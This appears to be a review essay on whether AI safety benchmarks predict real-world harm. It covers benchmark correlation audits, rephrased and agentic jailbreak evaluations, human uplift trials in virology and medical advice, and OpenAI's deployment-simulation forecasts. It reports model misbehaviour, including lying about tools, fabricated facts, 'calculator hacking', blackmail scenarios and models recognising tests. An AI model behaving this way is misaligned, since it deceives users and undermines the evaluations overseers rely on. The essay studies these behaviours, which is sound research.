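Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation between R-Judge and MMLU scores depended on how they scored R-Judge. It was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted accuracy on safe records alone. The same data could therefore support or undermine the claim that R-Judge measures general capability rather than safety.

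They then correlated three outside tests with a combined MMLU and GPQA score. More knowledgeable models were better at customer-service tasks (0.60), but knowledge was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance (0.08). In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (−0.44). This correlation was weaker (−0.16) in a larger group of 40 models, though the data can't establish whether the difference is real.

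The newer audit thus suggests that whether a safety benchmark tracks capability depends on the benchmark, the scoring rule and the models tested. It covers too few benchmarks to refute *Safetywashing*. MMLU and GPQA also test knowledge rather than planning or tool use, which matter more for agents.

Wang and colleagues found the strongest link between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, which gives a model 50 forbidden requests using three published jailbreak templates. After they removed whatever the knowledge score could predict from both sets of ranks, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The interval is wide partly because the models came from only eight developers, and models from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

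A high correlation is unsurprising because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. It is some evidence that AgentHarm measures this tendency rather than a quirk of its own tasks. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because AgentHarm's correlation with the blackmail and leaking scenarios was only 0.13. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the high correlation would drop to 0.46 and its interval would include zero.

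After controlling for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no detectable correlation between any of the three safety benchmarks and success at customer-service tasks. With about 20 models, however, they had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.6 or higher. They also acknowledge that none of their outside tests estimates harm in deployment. The correlation of 0.72 is with another test, not with recorded harm.

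### Reworded requests and agentic scenarios

A model that has learned to refuse the published wording of a dangerous request might comply when the request is reworded. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They grouped the items under the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

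The pipeline first gives each model the item as published. It then changes the wording, tone or framing, or asks the model to reconsider its first answer. Finally, it places the request in an agentic scenario with a system prompt, invented documents and a reason for the request. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

| Model | As published | Reworded or reframed | Agentic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
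| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 |
| Average of all 18 models | 75.7 | 75.3 | 71.5 |

Rewording the prompts lowered the average score by only 0.4 points, and no model's score moved by more than 3.5 points. If the models had merely memorised the published prompts, the drop would probably have been larger, although memorisation might carry over to close paraphrases.

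The agentic scenarios changed scores by between −20.5 and +8.2 points and also changed the ranking. Qwen 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the published items but almost 24 points lower in the scenarios. This fits Gringras's finding that the same scaffold can move two models' scores in opposite directions.

The scenarios may not be closer to real use, though. Emmerson and colleagues told the model that wrote them not to include any rules of conduct, yet the system prompt in their published example describes an assistant that works on propaganda campaigns without ethical constraints. A scenario like this may push some models to comply and make the danger more obvious to others.

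Some altered items may no longer test for the same harm as the originals. Emmerson and colleagues gave 96 pairs of original and altered items to one human rater, who didn't know how the items had been altered. The rater judged that 80 of the pairs (83%) tested for the same harm, but only 16 of the 24 harmful manipulation pairs and 4 of the 8 paraphrased manipulation pairs did. A change of a few points in a model's score could therefore come from a change in what the items test. Because the study used only one rater, it can't show how much another person would have disagreed.

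The paper's headline result, a drop of 14 to 37 points, is the difference between a model's average score over the altered versions and its worst-case score, which counts only the worst response to each item. It doesn't measure the effect of rewording. The worst-case score is always lower than the average unless all responses to each item get the same score. If a model failed 10% of the time, independently for each of five versions of an item, its average would be 90 and its worst-case score 59. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average of 89.9 and a worst-case score of 73.2, so its failures seem to cluster on certain items.

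The worst case is still the better guide to misuse by people who rephrase a request until it works, but the average is more relevant for users who ask once.

### What benchmarks leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked for gaps in what 210 safety benchmarks cover. They searched conference papers and preprints for safety-related keywords and classified the benchmarks in batches. They found no new patterns after the first 160 but continued to 210 to confirm this. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result. The sample is neither complete nor random, and Yu and colleagues treat their exact counts as indications of trends.

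They identify three limitations. The first is narrow coverage. While 170 of the benchmarks test for known risks with material written in advance, only 2 were able to reveal risks that nobody had anticipated. This is partly because a fixed list of prompts is poorly suited to finding unexpected risks. Narrow coverage becomes a problem when people read a good score as covering all risks, and only 72 of the benchmarks document their blind spots.

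Benchmarks also give little information about the size of a risk. Of the 210, 166 report a pass or failure rate as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity scale.

The third limitation is a weak connection between what a benchmark measures and real harm. For example, 143 of the benchmarks test only single exchanges, as AILuminate does.

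For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two outside coders rate 16 influential benchmarks on eight aspects of how people work with a model. None of the benchmarks scored verification support, meaning anything that helps users check an answer, such as sources, stated assumptions or a note about uncertainty. Only one even partly covered whether users can control how the model reaches its answer.

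Several of the 16, such as MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, test knowledge and reasoning, and nobody would expect them to score verification support. The gap matters more in tests used to judge safety. If two chatbots give the same wrong dose of a medicine, but one links to the official dosage and advises the user to check it, its user is more likely to catch the error. A test that marks only the dose would score both chatbots the same.

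### One model in different products

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that any claim about alignment, meaning whether an AI system behaves as people intend, should name the level at which someone collected the evidence. They distinguish four:

- **Model level:** what training has changed in the model, such as its weights.
- **Response level:** the quality of its answers to fixed inputs, which most benchmarks measure.
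- **Interaction level:** how it behaves over a conversation, for instance whether it asks about missing information.
- **Deployment level:** how a complete product works within an organisation, with its rules and human oversight.

Suppose two clinics use the same model. One clinic's software passes questions straight to the model, while the other's makes the model ask about current medicines and allergies first. A test of the bare model gives the same result for both, so it can't show which clinic gives safer advice. Like Mansouri and Arai's pairs of candidates, this example proves that a test can miss a relevant difference, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

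Vishwarupe and colleagues gave 15 medical, legal and technical questions to three models under four system prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders rated the transcripts without knowing which system prompt the model had received. One prompt told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and to offer ways to check the answer. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's verification score rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the top of the scale. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four prompts, and Llama 4 Scout showed at most a weak effect.

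Each of these averages comes from only 12 transcripts. The successful prompt was an instruction to do almost exactly what the coders were looking for, so Claude's result mainly shows that it follows such instructions. The same prompt worked with one model and not with another, so the choice of model clearly mattered, although Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the gap can't be closed at the model level.

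They also propose that evidence from a lower level sets an upper bound on claims about a higher one. Their own result contradicts this, because Claude did much better with the right system prompt than without it. A test of a bare model can overstate or understate the safety of a product built on it.

### From refusal rates to harm

Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies of proxies. For example, if the aim is to protect people from violent extremism, test designers write a set of prompts, a grader marks each reply as a refusal or a failure, and a percentage summarises the results. Each step can weaken the link between the score and the harm that people care about.

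As a partial remedy, they multiply the failure rate in each category by how often people make such requests. They take refusal rates from an existing benchmark and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, this gives the following estimates:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused per million queries |
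|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The refusal rates differ by less than 20 points, while the estimated number of failures differs by a factor of about a thousand. (The main text of the paper mixes up some of the values for sexual content and violence, but its appendix has them right.)

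Yu and colleagues write that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a single category but not for the total. Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85.1% of requests across the four categories, and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%. But Opus refused fewer requests for sexual content, by far the most common category, so its estimated total is about 20,000 unrefused requests per million queries, compared with about 13,700 for Llama. Weighting by severity could reverse the order again, since much of the sexual content may be harmless.

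The calculation also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. An evaluator would need to test this assumption separately, because multiplying by frequency doesn't test it.

In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate what a chatbot's copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users:

$$0.6\% \times 1\% \times 0.2\% \times 3.65\text{ million} \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000\text{ a year}$$

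The factors are GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on a jailbreak benchmark, the share of real queries that use a known jailbreak, the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, the number of queries per year, and a typical damages award. Yu and colleagues round the result to about $10,000 and present it as an illustration, not a prediction.

Several of the factors are very uncertain. The second factor assumes that every jailbreak attempt is a request for copyrighted text. If only 1 in 100 attempts were, the annual cost would be about $140. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives the largest awards too little weight for estimating an expected cost. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the annual cost would be around $180,000. The benchmark's failure rate is only one of five factors, and measuring it more precisely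 would do little to narrow this range.

A model's estimated total harm can depend more on its number of users than on its failure rate. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies equally often (12.5%) in conversations about suicide attempts. But they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate is useful for deciding where a safety improvement would help the most people, but it doesn't mean that a teenager is 14 times safer with Claude.

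These estimates come closer to measuring deployment risk than a refusal rate does, because they draw on evidence of how people use chatbots. But WildChat records people's prompts and the chatbot's replies, not what people did afterwards. Wang et al. and Emmerson et al. compared test results only with other test results. Checking any of these scores against harm would require records of injuries, losses or successful attacks that followed from a model's answers.

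## Trials with human participants

A chatbot's reply usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. Instructions for growing a virus are dangerous if the reader can follow them, and sound advice about chest pain protects only a reader who goes to hospital. The expected-harm formula includes this step in its severity term without listing it separately, and tests that end with the model's output do not measure it.

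A randomised trial can measure it. Researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a model, set both groups the same task and compare how many succeed. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance comes from access to the model. Biosecurity researchers call this difference uplift:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{with the model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{without it})$$

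A model-only test measures neither probability. The first depends on whether people ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out successfully. The second depends on what they could have found anyway, since even perfect instructions from a model add little for someone who would have found the same ones on the web. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap between health benchmarks and deployment to unstated assumptions of this kind. It argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish whether its proxy outcomes resemble the real ones.

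### Virology questions and laboratory work

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its questions are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Even experts scored only 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Language models do comparatively well on such questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 unpublished troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), even an open coding model that did no better than other open models roughly matched the experts on the VCT. But on 108 open-ended questions about flawed protocols, all the models in OpenAI's comparison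 scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, and the other 76 to use only the web, with AI tools blocked. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their VCT results and ran them without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous content.

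Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed useless ones. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. For safety, the trial used an adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease.

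Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

### Four successes against five

Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the other group's. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

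Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both predictions were much too high, but their ratio, 2.25, lies within the trial's interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

A statistical model that pools all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people, estimates that AI access makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the web group's 6.6% by that interval gives a range of about 4.5% to 15.5%.

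Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates, though. The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web group, and finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones.

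The trial therefore neither demonstrates uplift nor rules it out, though it makes a very large average effect on beginners unlikely, at least with these models. However, the average may not be the right quantity for biosecurity, where the worry is that one person in thousands succeeds. A model could make no difference to most beginners and still enable a few gifted ones to succeed, and a trial of 153 people would be unlikely to detect this.

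### How beginners used the models

The transcripts help explain why participants didn't produce viruses even though the models answered virology questions well. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the web group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

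A model can beat experts who score 21.1% and still get most answers wrong. Beginners often can't spot errors that an expert might. Experts also wrote the benchmark questions, using technical language and including the relevant details, while a beginner has to work out what to ask.

Participants also didn't always use the models' capabilities. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though judging cell health is partly visual. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

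### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, enough to give a clearer result. Each participant imagined being in one or two of ten medical situations, such as having a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five levels of care, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each situation, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

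Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever it would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 responses. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Relevant condition came up when people used the model | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
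|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the level of care and significantly better on the conditions. Based on the models' own results alone, one would have expected participants with a model to do better than the control group.

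About 26 points of the loss occurred before the model gave its advice. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were right, so they did hardly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

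The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told that it was an emergency and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

Some of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring, which accepted any answer that included a correct condition and didn't penalize wrong ones. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. Models had no such advantage on the level of care, where everyone gave a single answer, but models alone still scored about 12 points higher than their users.

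### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers would save a lot of money if a cheaper test could predict such results. Bean and colleagues tried two. They first gave the models 236 questions from the MedQA benchmark, written in the style of medical licensing exams and covering the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%, and the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated.

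They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results were also too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing the level of care, people did only 2 to 3 points better. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

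With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough, and a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. They also compare scenarios, whereas a buyer or regulator mostly wants to compare models. The trial provides only three data points for comparing models, but they are discouraging for model-only tests. GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points on the level of care when the models worked alone. With users, the trial's test statistics imply that both were within about 2 points of the control group.

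### The 300,000 medical interactions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed research review, cites a much larger study as evidence that benchmarks don't predict real-world behaviour. It reports that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across "more than 300,000 real interactions".

Bhimani, Miller and colleagues' *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025) evaluated only four versions of one telephone agent, Polaris, which gives patients information, follows up on their care and handles administration. According to *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the product announcement by its developer, Hippocratic AI, the callers were nurses and doctors rather than patients. The company hired 6,234 of them to make 307,038 test calls, which the announcement counts separately from 1.85 million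 calls with patients.

The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the latest. Advice that could have caused severe harm rose from 0.06% of calls to 0.10% in the next version, then fell to zero. The abstract compares the versions with each other, not with their benchmark scores, so it provides little support for the claim the Safety Report cites it for.

Catching rare errors takes many calls. Nine times out of ten, a test of 100 calls would miss an error that occurs in 0.10% of calls. Even a very large test can miss rarer errors. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a later paper on the same product, reports 99.58% correct advice for the final version, and the width of its confidence interval implies about 60,000 calls. If none of those calls contained a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 20,000, or about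 90 severe errors in 1.85 million calls.

Polaris 1.0 scores 96.79% in the first paper and 93.23% in the second, so the exact percentages need some caution. The developer also evaluated its own product. Professionals who play patients know which symptoms matter, so they may never run into the problem that badly hurt the results of Bean and colleagues' participants, but they may also probe for mistakes harder than a patient would.

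### When people get more out of a model than the test did

Bean's participants and Hong's both got less from the models than model-only results suggested. A benchmark therefore overstates the danger if beginners can't use a model's knowledge of virology, but it overstates the protection a model offers if patients can't use its knowledge of medicine.

People can also do more with a model than it did in the test, because they bring their own knowledge and tools. Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps and a trained biologist can do nine of them. A model that can do only the remaining step would score 10% on a test of the whole project, yet it would enable the biologist to complete it. Barnett and Thiergart describe the inference that a model is safe because it failed a proxy task, which would be wrong in this case.

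Hong's trial contains a mild example of people filling such gaps. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because biologists usually learn it by watching a colleague, but more than half of the web group managed it without AI. A text model's inability to demonstrate a technique matters less if its user can watch a video. Hong and colleagues also cite recent projects in which AI systems sped up trained researchers' work, and specialised biology tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis.

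Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will use AI well, however. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. Evaluators can't safely assume the direction of the mismatch for a new group of users without testing them.

### Costs, substitutes and outdated models

Trials can be cheap if the task fits on a screen. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all. Hong and colleagues' participants spent roughly 22,600 paid hours in a laboratory, but the trial was still too small to detect a rise in success from 6.6% to 9.2%, which is about what the pooled estimate suggests. Detecting a rise of that size would take around 1,300 people in each group.

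No ethics review board would approve the most informative version of either trial, in which beginners would try to make a dangerous virus or people with a suspected brain haemorrhage would rely on a chatbot. Researchers have to use substitutes, and each one adds an assumption, as capture-the-flag exercises do in a safety case. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and let people attempt the tasks separately, all of which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Bean's participants had a clear written description of their symptoms and were not in pain or afraid.

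The choice of participants, by contrast, can lead a trial to understate the risk. A state programme or a disgruntled virologist would start with far more skill than an undergraduate with four hours of training in how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A study of experts would come closer, but experts are scarcer and cost more, and many could complete the tasks without help, which leaves less room to measure uplift.

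Trial results also go out of date quickly. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Hong's trial was faster, but the models still changed while it was running, and GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the end. The trial's result applies to that mix of models and can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026, which may be better at the sequence analysis that beginners failed at in 2025. A benchmark can be rerun on a new model overnight, whereas a laboratory trial takes months.

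Researchers could use an expensive trial to calibrate a cheap test. If they ran the same trial with several models whose benchmark scores differed widely, they could see how much uplift comes with a given gain in score. Even then, the relationship would hold only for the users and tasks in the trial. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) draws the comparison with medicines, which go through trials before approval but still cause side effects that appear only once doctors prescribe them to other patients and for other purposes.

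## Test forecasts compared with behaviour after release

After a model's release, a developer that keeps records of real conversations can check how well its safety tests predicted the model's behaviour, but only if those tests produced forecasts. Most safety scores aren't forecasts. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 a set of difficult prompts about sexual content, 6.7% of the replies broke its rules. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, 0.11% of replies contained forbidden sexual content, a rate about 60 times lower. OpenAI chose the test prompts because earlier models had failed on them, so the test result can be accurate without showing how often users would see such a reply.

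In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast real-world rates for OpenAI's own models and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Their study is probably the most direct measurement so far of how faithful a safety test is.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

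1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. OpenAI fixes the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
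5. After release, the same grader marks a sample of the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and later asked what the hotels would cost. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to that question and has GPT-5.4 answer it. If the reply cites a web search that never happened, the grader flags it for lying about tools.

Because the sample is random, how often a situation appears in it reflects how common that situation is. The sample therefore supplies the frequencies *p(c)* in the expected-harm formula, which AILuminate sets by convention. The new model's replies supply the failure rates *f(m,c)*. Severity is still missing from the formula's inputs. The procedure is as fixed as AILuminate's, but the prompts change as people's use of ChatGPT changes.

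### Four releases and 20 behaviours

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 of them date from the two weeks that began a week after GPT-5.4's release.

The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply in both the simulations and the real conversations.

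The team filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. It made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore blind, but the team didn't finish them before release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it reconstructed forecasts afterwards.

The team compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was Challenging Prompts, the set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for launch decisions, which covers nine of the content categories. The other was a forecast of no change, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did.

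### Which behaviours would become more common

Among content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the problem would get better or worse in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. None of the models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's success on extremism is also fragile. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, about one extra reply in a sample of 200,000.

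The simulation had no advantage for smaller changes. It got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in 9. A wrong direction matters less when the rate hardly changes, but nobody knows before release which rates will change substantially.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

Deployment simulation can also forecast the actual rate of each behaviour. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

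| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same for rare and common behaviours. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

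These figures are less impressive than they seem, because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. Anyone who knows that fabricated facts are far more frequent than support for extremism will get a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast of no change, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

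For the formal test, the team had chosen in advance a score that measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were correct:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of real replies and *K* is the number the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the forecast of no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. With a p-value of 0.66, the study does not support the hypothesis that the simulation is more accurate than the forecast of no change.

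The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. The forecast for lying about tools was a clear success, since a developer who expected no change would have missed a threefold increase. The forecast for fabricated facts worsened the average slightly more than that success improved it, and the forecast for calculator hacking worsened it further.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison puts the forecast of no change at a disadvantage, because it selects the cases where that forecast was badly wrong. A developer can only select by the forecast. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times for eight behaviours, and five of them moved in the predicted direction. (The team's own directional test compares simulated rates for both models,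 which removes some of the error.)

The simulation beat the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). The p-value was 0.006 before the team corrected a calculation mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse, so Williams and colleagues don't treat the result as confirmatory. They also corrected a copying error that had made the simulation look better against the no-change baseline. Both corrections made OpenAI's method look worse, which is somewhat reassuring given that the company was studying its own product.

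### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and then behaves as if it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one (environment error) or because people's conversations have changed since the sample (conversation-sample error). To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own period of use. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

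$$\frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{simulated rate, new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{simulated rate, new conversations}}{\text{simulated rate, old conversations}}$$

The first ratio on the right is the environment error, because its numerator and denominator use the same model and mix of conversations. The second is the conversation-sample error, because only the conversations differ.

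For calculator hacking, the total error is a factor of about 21 (35.2/1.7). Williams and colleagues report that with a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. Even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the simulation could have produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000, compared with 35 in real use.

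Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so the model may not misuse it in the same way if the simulated browser works differently from the one in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues suspect that the forecast was wrong mainly because the software that ran the simulation differed from the software that runs the product. OpenAI has since fixed that difference, but Williams and colleagues don't report a new forecast for calculator hacking that would show whether the fix worked.

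Error from the conversation sample was probably small because the four models were similar and people used them for similar things. It could be much larger if a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, because users would bring it different requests. For the typical behaviour, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was changing its system prompts at the time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

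Environment error is harder to remove for agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files and online services. OpenAI can't run an untested model on live systems to see whether it does damage, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. This second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only connections to online services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

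The team checked realism by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asking which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the team had adjusted the simulator over eight rounds to fool this judge, so a different judge might still tell the two apart. The study also includes forecasts for GPT-5.5's internal use but doesn't compare them with the outcome.

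### How often a test looks like a test

A simulated conversation begins with something a real person wrote, so a model should be less likely to recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised the tests. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for any thoughts about how someone might monitor or score it.

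| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The traditional tests included public and private sets on mathematics, coding, scheming and cheating. The classifier usually relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In real use, most of its false alarms came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

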